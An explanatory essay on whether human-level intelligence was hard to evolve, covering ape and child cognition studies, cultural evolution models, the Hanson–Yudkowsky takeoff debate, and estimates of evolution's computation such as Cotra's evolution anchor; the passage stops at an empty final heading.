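### Toddlers and apes

If human brains are better at everything, small children should beat apes at every kind of task. If humans are specialised for learning from each other, children should be ahead mainly on social tasks. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each took the same 16 tests, which lasted three to five hours in total. The table gives average scores for each group of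 tests and for some individual tests.

| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

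The children did no better than chimpanzees on tasks involving objects, but far better on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills let children acquire other distinctively human abilities. They suggested that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few such abilities.

The results are also consistent with humans having better brains. The children did better on several tests of cause and effect too, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Guessing could earn marks on 90% of the physical tests but only a third of the social ones, which tends to hide differences in physical reasoning. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, whereas the children's brains still had years to grow. Equal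 scores at the children's age cannot show how much of an adult's advantage comes from culture and how much from a brain that matures slowly.

The experimenters were also human, which may have helped the children on the social tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same tasks found no sign that apes do better with their own kind.

### The case for better brains

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he starts from the fact that nearly everything an animal eats has evolved defences against being eaten. Other predators take many generations to evolve a way round these defences, but people can invent a trap or a method of removing poison within a lifetime, by reasoning about causes and working together.

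Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt in which Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon combined tradition with improvisation. They lit a slow-burning fire at one entrance to a burrow, found the other entrances from the escaping smoke and sealed them. They dug several holes without success. Then one man pushed a knotted vine into the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the surface for the knot, and they dug in the right place.

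Pinker accepts that people depend on what they learn from each other. He argues that know-how, language and cooperation make each other more valuable, and that ancestors who had grasping hands, ate some meat and lived in groups had more to gain from all three. He disagrees with Boyd and colleagues mainly about where new techniques come from. He thinks people usually work them out, while Boyd and colleagues think many arise by luck and spread without anyone understanding them. In Fiji, for example, pregnant women avoid fish that are likely to contain toxins, but give quite different reasons for doing so. Both sides have good examples, but neither has measured what proportion of techniques arose in each way.

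Anatomy suggests that the human brain could have become more capable without becoming a new kind of brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count the neurons in whole brains. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times heavier, but among primates it is only about 11 times heavier. A rodent brain with as many neurons as ours, about 86 billion, would weigh roughly 35 kilograms.

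*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the weight and proportions that the primate pattern predicts for its number of neurons. That number is unusually large. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* says we have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans. If that accounts for most of our advantage, evolution got from ape to human largely by adding neurons, which is encouraging for engineers who can add hardware cheaply. But a change in how neurons connect could also have mattered a great deal, and a neuron count would reveal little about it.

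Extra neurons also need extra energy. Herculano-Houzel argues that our ancestors got it by learning to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available. People learn to cook from each other, so even this explanation requires some culture before the brain reached its present size.

### Brains and culture driving each other

Better brains and accumulated culture may each have caused the other. The human brain roughly tripled in size during the last two million years. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), Henrich thinks the need to acquire and store cultural knowledge drove this growth. Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Henrich and colleagues (2018) explored the idea with a simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. The simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals and ran for 200,000 generations, equivalent to 5 or 6 million years of human evolution.

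Each individual had a brain of size b and an amount of useful knowledge a, which could not exceed b. Its chance of dying before it could reproduce was

(b² ÷ 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

The first part is the risk of death that comes with having a brain, which rises faster than the brain's size. The second is the protection that knowledge gives, with λ measuring how much a little knowledge helps. With a brain of size 50 and λ = 2, an individual who knew nothing had a 25% chance of dying, while one whose brain was full of knowledge had a chance of about 3.4%. A large brain was therefore worth having only if there was knowledge to put in it.

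Simulated individuals could acquire knowledge by learning alone or from others, and their genes influenced which they did. In most runs, the populations continued to learn mainly alone, because copying is useless until somebody knows something worth copying. But under a narrow range of conditions, a feedback loop began. Knowledge supported larger groups, which held more knowledge, and individuals who could store and copy more of it had more descendants. The loop needed accurate copying, enough people to learn from, and a society in which a few individuals did not have nearly all the children.

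The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among the simulated species that relied on social learning and 0.42 among those that learned mainly alone. In real primates it is between 0.48 and 0.61. These figures give the simulation only modest support, since other theories also predict that primates in larger groups have larger brains, and the simulation assumed that brain size limits knowledge. The simulation does show that asking whether brains or culture came first may be a mistake.

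It also suggests that human-level intelligence could be rare even if it required no difficult invention in the brain. Many planets might have clever animals that never accumulate enough knowledge for copying one another to be worthwhile. That would count against premise 2, but it would not make AI harder, because engineers already have the knowledge.

### Chimpanzees, bumblebees and open-endedness

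Two experiments from March 2024 are evidence against the view, held by many researchers until recently, that only humans can learn from others what they could not have invented alone.

In the first study, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, at a Zambian sanctuary. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer back. None succeeded in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned the skill during 39 two-hour sessions per group. Each of the 14 had first watched at least nine successes, but another chimpanzee watched 406 and never learned.

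Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bumblebees a two-step puzzle box. A bee had to push a blue tab, which gave no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies without a trained demonstrator had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, and no bee opened one. Of 15 bees that each foraged beside a trained demonstrator for up to about 13 hours, five learned to open the box.

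In both experiments, people devised the technique and taught it to the first animal. To train the bees, they even had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab. The results therefore show that these animals can learn a technique they did not invent, but not that they build on one another's improvements, which is what makes culture cumulative.

Wild chimpanzees provide some evidence of that. Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation* reports that Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic data from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities with records of 15 foraging behaviours. The simplest behaviours had no connection with past migration between communities, but the use of several tools in sequence did. We would expect this if chimpanzees rarely invent such methods and females carry them to new groups. The University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time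 Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* adds that communities with the complex version of a technique tended to have had contact with communities that had simpler versions. This suggests that the complex versions grew out of the simple ones, although nobody observed this directly.

Chimpanzees' social learning has clear limits, however. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn how to make and use sharp stone flakes under six different conditions. Human ancestors were making such flakes over 2.5 million years ago.

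If animal cultures can accumulate, something else must explain why they stay so small. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human and animal cultures with other ways parents influence their offspring. They concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. Leafcutter ants, for instance, have passed down their own strains of fungus for millions of years. Morgan and Feldman argue that human culture differs because it can produce unlimited variety, whereas the other systems change for a time and then stop.

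In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that animals may be unable to hold nested plans in mind, which would limit what their cultures can contain. His example of a nested plan is making his sons' breakfast, which involves fetching pots, adding ingredients in order, cooking and serving, each with smaller steps inside it. If Morgan is right, the cultural account still needs an improvement in individual thinking, but perhaps only one. His idea is a hypothesis, and Morgan and Feldman do not estimate how hard the change was to evolve.

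### A small change with large results

The argument over human origins became part of the discussion of AI in 2008, when Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly machines might overtake people. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees, although the two species are separated by a few million years of ordinary natural selection and about a threefold difference in brain size. He inferred that improvements to a mind do not bring diminishing returns as it approaches human level, so a fairly small advance in design might take an AI from well below human ability to far above it.

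Hanson thought the decisive change was the ability to share and accumulate innovations. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Better brains cannot easily explain the accelerations that came with farming and industry. Hanson expected that AI would also need a vast stock of knowledge from many sources, and he praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand.

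A cultural threshold would explain Yudkowsky's observation but weaken his inference. If a modest change in the brain let knowledge accumulate, the gap between chimpanzees and modern people comes mostly from thousands of generations of culture. The gap is then a poor guide to how much one more improvement in design would add, because a civilisation can cross that threshold only once. Yudkowsky's side can reply that who benefits from culture still depends on the brain. People have raised chimpanzees at home and taught them many signs, but none has acquired a full human language.

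In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different objection to the chimpanzee comparison. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, so they may have been far worse at it than their brains allowed. Human ancestors improved quickly once such abilities began to affect survival. Engineers aim at useful abilities from the start, so they should not expect a similar jump. But if much of the jump came from redirecting abilities that apes already had, human-level intelligence was not very hard to reach *from an ape*. This agrees with the hard-steps calculation, which found that two hard steps since the split from chimpanzees were very unlikely.

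AI research offers some evidence for each side. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed programs trained on human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a good design can do without accumulated human knowledge, and Hanson answered that Go is a narrow task. Language models later learned to discuss almost any subject by training on an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. But they used one general learning method rather than hand-entered facts like Cyc's, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

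### Text as inherited culture

If human-level ability needs a long accumulation of knowledge, copying the design of a human brain would not be enough to produce AGI. The copy would start out like a newborn and need an upbringing. Engineers can supply much of what it would need to learn, because people have written so much down.

A language model begins its training with almost no knowledge. It receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. The training program then calculates a penalty from the probability p that the model gave to the word that really came next:

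penalty = −ln p

The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. Grammar, facts and methods all help to predict the next word. A model is more likely to correctly predict the end of a sentence about preparing bitter manioc if its settings reflect what the soaking is for. It can therefore learn a practice much as a child does, without having to rediscover it, and it can pick up common errors in the same way.

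Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), or perhaps 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read that much, nearly as long as our species has existed.

Sharing what a model has learned is also much easier than teaching a person. In Henrich's equation, a population loses a skill when α, the amount by which learners typically fall short of the expert, is too large. A copy of a trained model has the same weights as the original, so α is zero and no skill is lost, however few copies there are.

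In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope used this difference to argue that human history is a poor guide to sudden jumps in AI. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, because genes cannot store it. Human abilities grew very quickly once culture let people pass on what they had learned. Pope argued that AI developers have never faced this obstacle, since they already train systems on accumulated knowledge and keep the results. AI therefore has no comparable barrier whose removal would cause a similar burst of progress.

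The same difference weakens inferences from how much time or computation evolution took. Natural selection had to produce an animal that could start a culture when there was little worth copying, and that could also feed itself and raise its young, whereas an AI only has to learn from a culture that already exists. Evolution could therefore have used far more computation than engineers need. For engineers who want to do without human text, the evolutionary figure could be too low, because it includes the brains of foragers but leaves out the work of the billions of people who later developed science and mathematics.

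Training on text still leaves some difficulties. A child hears something like 100 million words by the age of about 13, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what Llama 3 received, so evolution produced a way of learning that needs far less language. People have also never written down much of what they know. Franklin's officers had a well-stocked library but starved among people who could have taught them to hunt seals. An AI that learns only from writing has similar gaps in skills that depend on touch, practice or unrecorded local knowledge, which its developers have to fill with other data or trial and error.

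An AI that reached human level by learning from human writing would not confirm premise 2 either. It would show that intelligence can be built in a world that already contains it, but we would learn very little from it about how often evolution produces the first species able to write.

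## If blind evolution found intelligence, should engineers find it too?

Even if premise 2 of the evolutionary argument is true and intelligence was not hard to evolve, the argument still needs premise 3, that engineers can then build AGI without extreme difficulty. Engineers can plan, which should give them an advantage over evolution. But evolution had resources that no laboratory has, and engineers still cannot build some of the oldest things it produced.

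### What slowed evolution down

Evolution has no foresight, so a mutation normally spreads only if it immediately helps the animals that carry it. If a better design needs two changes, each harmful without the other, evolution will rarely get both. An engineer can accept a worse design for a while, knowing that a later change will make up for it.

This is how populations get stuck on Wright's local peaks. In vertebrate eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-detecting cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. In octopus eyes, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. Probably no series of small improvements leads from one layout to the other, and vertebrates have kept theirs for about 500 million years.

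Natural selection also favours survival and reproduction, which greater intelligence does not always help. Shulman and Bostrom point out that better brains can use more energy and take longer to mature, and that these drawbacks may outweigh the benefits.

Population genetics shows how much this can slow progress. If a new mutation increases its carriers' expected number of offspring by a small fraction *s*, its chance of spreading through a large population is about 2*s*. Otherwise it dies out by chance, usually within a few generations. With an advantage of 1%, about 98% of such mutations disappear. If the extra food a better brain needs cuts the advantage to 0.1%, about 99.8% disappear, and the rest take roughly ten times as long to spread. Any later improvement that depends on the first is delayed too. An engineer, by contrast, can select for intelligence directly and keep every improvement.

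Much of evolution involved traits other than intelligence, such as metabolism and immunity. Parasites evolve ways past an immune system, the immune system evolves new defences, and after millions of years neither side may be ahead. The same lethal mutations also occur again and again, whereas an engineer who has seen a change fail can avoid it and similar changes.

The usual way of training neural networks is more efficient still. In a network with N adjustable settings, a small random change is as likely to hurt performance as to improve it, and its effect is typically about 1/√N as large as that of the best change of the same size. For a billion settings, that is about 1/30,000. Training programs calculate the best small change to all the settings at once, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. Evolution has no comparable way to calculate which mutations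 would help an animal.

### What evolution had that engineers lack

Evolution could test huge numbers of designs at the same time. About 10^19 insects are alive today, and each one's nervous system has to cope with real physics and predators. Engineers who simulated such an environment would have to compute all of it, and a perfectly accurate simulation would take an infeasible amount of computing. Using robots would avoid the need to simulate physics, but the robots could only evolve at the speed of real life. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important stages of evolution with robots might take millions of years.

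They doubt that intelligence needs so much realism, and suggest that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. The success of systems trained on text supports their view on language and reasoning, but is weaker evidence about physical skills.

Evolution also had molecular machinery that engineers cannot copy. A fertilised egg can grow into a self-repairing animal with a brain, and a human brain runs on only about 20 watts. Bacteria were copying themselves from simple raw materials more than 3 billion years ago. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the 1940s, but nobody has built one that can gather raw materials and make a complete copy of itself. This counts against Moravec's claim that nature should contain nothing too difficult for technology, at least if "too difficult" means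 beyond what engineers can do in a few decades of trying.

Engineers can sometimes get the same result as evolution in another way. Certain bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia at several hundred degrees and very high pressure. Factories now make it in vast quantities, although chemists have not managed to do so at ordinary temperatures on that scale.

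### Is intelligence more like carrying cargo or catching fish?

Flight is another case in which engineers achieved the result without copying the method. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust. In 1799 the engineer George Cayley proposed separating the two, with a fixed wing for lift and another device for thrust. Evolution can test a wing only as part of a whole bird, but in 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel, so they could reject a bad wing without building an aircraft around it.

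In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) compares intelligence to flight. Planes fly faster, higher and farther than birds and carry more, but no plane can plunge into a lake after a fish or drop silently from a branch onto a mouse. Zador thinks general intelligence is similarly specialised, and that the abilities people call "general" match human capacities so closely that only a machine structured like a brain could have them all.

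When Zador wrote this, artificial networks were far behind a four-year-old at language and reasoning. Language models overtook four-year-olds within a few years, using a design little like the neocortex, so a brain-like structure was less necessary than Zador expected. Machines have had more trouble with two other tasks he said they could not do, building a nest and loading a dishwasher. AGI has to match human results on cognitive tasks, and for most of those tasks the result matters more than the method, as it does when a plane carries cargo.

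### What fits in a genome

Zador also offers a reason to think that the brain's starting design is fairly short. Each of the human genome's 3 billion letters is one of four kinds and so holds two bits of information, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, in all. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections, which makes 10^14 connections in all. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a complete list of which neurons connect to which would need

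10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. The tiny worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so the same kind of list would take up about 7 kilobytes of its 25-megabyte genome.

The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, not a plan of the finished wiring. A rule as short as "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a brain of any size, though a very simple one. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

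This is encouraging for engineers because nobody has to design 10^14 connections. The genome's 750 megabytes also have to specify the rest of the body, and by common estimates selection has preserved only about a tenth of the genome. In AI systems, too, a short design can produce a large result. A few thousand lines of code can define and train a language model, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion learned settings.

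But a short design can still be very hard to find. A 16-byte encryption key, for example, has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. The genome's size therefore limits how long the design is, but not how much searching it takes to find it. A short rule can also take an enormous amount of computation to carry out. One of Zador's examples is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game.

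The 750 megabytes also leave out what turns a genome into a working mind. A genome needs a living cell to read it, and chemistry folds the proteins and moves the molecules as the brain grows. A programmer running the same instructions on a computer would have to replace both. After birth, experience adds far more data. By one estimate, a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, enough to equal the genome in ten minutes, although much of that data is repetitive.

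### Is pretraining a crude form of evolution?

Zador thinks animals depend less on learning than many AI researchers assume. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Evolution sets an animal's starting point, and learning builds on it during the animal's life. An artificial network usually starts with random settings, so its training has to do the work of both evolution and learning. This is one reason AI can need much more data than a child even if its learning method is no worse.

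The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar point in October 2025 in reply to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Sutton had argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that imitating people was the wrong basis for intelligence. According to Karpathy's summary, which MarketNews reposted, Sutton wants to build Alan Turing's "child machine", which learns by interacting with the world. It would skip pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict human writing, and it would not train on examples of the right response. Animals may watch one another, but no animal directly controls another's movements to teach it.

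Karpathy answered that animals do not start from nothing either. A baby zebra can run within minutes of birth, which it could not do if it had to begin with random muscle movements. Engineers cannot rerun the evolution that gave the zebra this start, so they pretrain models on data from the internet, which Karpathy likened to a crude version of evolution.

Andrej Karpathy did not think evolution and AI training produce the same kind of intelligence. In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said "we're not doing training by evolution" but by imitation of humans, and he called the results ghosts instead of animals. *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* quotes his suggestion that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds.

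*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* describes a difficulty Patel raised with the comparison. Evolution has to compress everything it passes on into about 3 gigabytes of DNA (counting each letter as a full byte), so it mainly provides a way to learn. Pretraining can pass on hundreds of gigabytes of settings, which contain a great deal of knowledge. Sutton could therefore be right that language models lack an animal's ability to keep learning from experience, but this doesn't show that imitation is a dead end. Developers already take models that began by imitating people and train them further with rewards, for example on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

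### A proof that learning from people is infeasible

Some researchers believe that learning from human behaviour cannot produce human-level AI in any realistic amount of time. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof of this.

They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to behave like a person slightly more often than chance. Suppose there are |B| possible behaviours, and a person might display |Bₛ| of them in situation s. A random choice is then human-like with probability |Bₛ|/|B|, and the program passes if

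chance of a human-like choice ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n measures how complex the situations are. The margin ε can shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

The proof relies on a different problem. You receive examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a promise that either a short, fast program can predict every answer or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which is true. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that this problem is intractable, meaning that, on standard assumptions, the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of n.

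If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could run it on some of the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it did better than chance, you would know that the perfect program existed. That would be a fast solution to a problem that has none, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" and say careful tests will show how they differ from people.

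Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. The examples in Hirahara's problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns designed to be impossible to decipher. The proof therefore rules out a fast method that learns *all* such patterns, but it doesn't rule out one that learns human behaviour, which is a particular pattern with a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess.

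The same proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used in AI research, though programs had been labeling them well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

People can carry out almost any algorithm, including encryption, so a defender of the proof could argue that human behaviour contains undecipherable patterns too. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that a system might be able to learn the pattern if its data included their written working. If the data left out both the working and the secret key, learning the pattern would be impossible, but it would also be an unnatural test of intelligence. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that AGI can be learned from data.

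Language models are further evidence against the conclusion. A model that guessed the next piece of a word at random from 100,000 options would be right once in 100,000 times, and real models do far better on human writing. Writing is only one kind of behaviour, but Dr. Ingenia's program had to beat chance only slightly. Also, AGI has to match human performance, which does not require acting like a human. A machine that never made our arithmetic mistakes would be less human-like but no less capable.

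Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that evolution is a random search with the same limits on computation as any other, so it isn't a counterexample either, even though it produced human minds in a limited time with a limited number of animals. If thinking well is intractable, saying that evolution gave us good mental shortcuts leaves unexplained how evolution found them. In their model, finding a good set of fast shortcuts is itself intractable. A mind that compares every possible action is easy to find because its program is short, but it would be far too slow to use.

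Evolution may have found intelligence by luck. The paper *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* rejects this explanation, comparing it to seeing a coin land tails 100 times in a row and calling it luck without checking whether the coin was fair. The comparison overlooks the observation selection effect. If enough people toss coins and only those who get 100 tails survive to ask why, luck is a good explanation for what the survivors saw.

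But anyone who accepts premise 2 has already ruled out that much luck. The remaining possibility, which Rich and colleagues themselves suggest, is that the world is somehow "friendly" to both thought and evolution because the problems that arise in it tend to be solvable. We could then learn little from the general proofs of intractability about the particular problem evolution solved, or about the one engineers face in the same world.

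## How much computation did evolution use, and does that limit what AI needs?

If every other method of building AGI failed, engineers could in principle rerun evolution on a computer. Premise 3E of the evolutionary argument is that computers will soon be fast enough for this. Judging this premise requires an estimate of how much computation evolution used. That amount might also be an upper limit on the computation needed to build AGI by any method, because engineers should be able to search at least as well as blind selection does.

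Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and a computer's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom began with the view that the discoveries relevant to AI lie in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. To repeat that part of evolution, a program would have to simulate the brains of the competing animals. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons and many smaller insects have only a few thousand, so assuming 10^5 for every insect is generous. That gives 10^24 insect neurons, and multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10^25. Before farming, there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, so humans hardly affect the total.

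The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second and an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million. A model that also represents the neuron's separate parts could take 10^10, while one that lumps neurons together might need only about 1 for each. Shulman and Bostrom wanted to fit a billion years of evolution into one year, so everything has to run 10^9 times faster than life:

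neurons × FLOP per second for each × speed-up = speed required

- cheapest neurons: 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP per second
- most detailed neurons: 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP per second

The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The top figure matches, but the bottom one would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP per second, less than any model the paper mentions. The bottom figure should apparently be 10^34.

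Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even a century of faster computers would not close the gap, and the correction fits that conclusion better. The leading supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate gives a factor of about 10^15, which would bring the supercomputer to 10^31 FLOP per second. Their conclusion is clearly true only if the bottom of the range is higher than that.

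### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated evolution's total computation, not the speed needed to repeat it in a year. Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes the full derivation.

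The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds. For the typical animal she took a nematode, a tiny worm. Something like 10^21 nematodes are alive at once, and she allowed each 10^4 FLOP per second, so together they perform 10^25. Today's 7 billion people, at 10^15 each, perform nearly as much, but for most of the period there were no people at all. The evolution anchor is then

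10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Shulman and Bostrom's corrected low figure gives almost the same total, since 10^34 FLOP per second for one year is about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The agreement is partly luck. At 10^4 FLOP per second for the whole nematode, each of its 302 neurons performs about 33 FLOP per second. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would have performed about 10^43 FLOP.

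The anchor was one of six in Cotra's forecast. Three of the others estimate the computation needed to train a neural network that computes about as much as a brain. They differ in the "horizon", roughly how long the system must wait to learn whether an action worked. The table uses the figures in *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Anchor | Training cost (FLOP) | Weight |
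|---|---|---|
| Everything a brain computes while a child grows up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Network with as many settings as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

These weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

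Cotra treated 10^41 as close to an upper bound, but not a certain one. The figure would be right if human methods were about as efficient as natural selection, and she expected them to be more efficient. For example, natural populations grew as large as their food supply allowed, which was probably far larger than a search for intelligence requires.

Much of the total also has little to do with the change from ape to human. Suppose that 10^7 human ancestors were alive at any given time in the 6 million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees, and that each of their brains performed 10^15 FLOP per second. Even with these generous figures, their brains would have performed only about 2 × 10^36 FLOP in all, a fifty-thousandth of the anchor.

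### The cost of a world

Sempere objects that the anchor counts only the computation done by brains, although a simulation would also have to compute what the animals sense, just as even a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board.

Ahuja and Schmidt quantify this objection in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. A computer that can run the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, so running it for the whole 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Running a machine used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere for the same time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Either would add less than a billionth to the 10^41 FLOP estimate.

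But those figures cover only one simulated world, and a single game of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms. If each worm needed its own game, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP, some 50 million times the anchor. Since the anchor includes only 10^4 FLOP per second for each brain, any environment that required more than that per animal would make up most of the total. A much higher estimate comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who supposed that the program must track every atom. With 10^10 people of 10^28 atoms each, a factor of 10^6 for everything else, and one FLOP per atom per second, the total is 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the factor of 10^6 is arbitrary and that real molecular simulations require far more than one FLOP per atom.

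Cotra assumed that running the AI would take much more computation than running its environment. In a passage from her report, quoted in the comments on Sempere's post, she defends this assumption for systems that work only with text, code, images, audio and video. She also suggests that some abstract mathematical worlds could take little computation to run and still be rich enough to produce great intelligence. Language models support her assumption so far, because supplying a page of text takes almost no computation. The objection still applies to attempts to evolve animal-like agents from scratch.

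Lin (2022), in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, added two requirements: simulated bodies to connect the brains to their world, and a way to describe all the kinds of brain that evolution could try. Lin did not expect the simulated world to delay progress, although it might take a large share of the computation, and was more worried about describing the range of brains. Brains have complicated feedback connections and can change their wiring during life. Nobody knows how to specify a set of designs as broad as the one evolution searched, and more computing power would not solve that problem.

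### A limit from sunlight

Nearly all life runs on sunlight, and computation uses energy, so the Sun's output limits how much computing living things could have done. A 2016 physics paper, *The free energy requirements of biological organisms*, applies this limit to the whole biosphere. The forecaster Ege Erdil used it to calculate a rough figure for evolution.

Erdil began with Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

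E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, this is 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then reduced this for several reasons:

- One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
- Only 1% to 0.1% of the energy goes into evolution.
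- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 kelvin.

Together, these adjustments lower the estimate by a factor of 10^10 to 10^13. Erdil's final estimate was 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit by assuming that nature turns energy into computation no more efficiently than people do. They report caps of 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 based on the whole body's, both slightly below Cotra's anchor. Their method seems to give much higher caps. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. The Earth receives 4 × 10^33 joules over a billion years, enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP at that efficiency. If only 0.1% to 1% of the energy counts, as Erdil supposed, the result is still 10^44 to 10^45 FLOP, which supports his figure rather than the lower caps.

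Sunlight limits how much computation nature could have done, but not how much a simulation of nature would need. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that a computer may need far more energy to imitate a process than the process itself used. So 10^45 is a fairly safe upper limit on the computation done by nervous systems, but it doesn't answer Sempere's objection.

### Ten seconds of evolution

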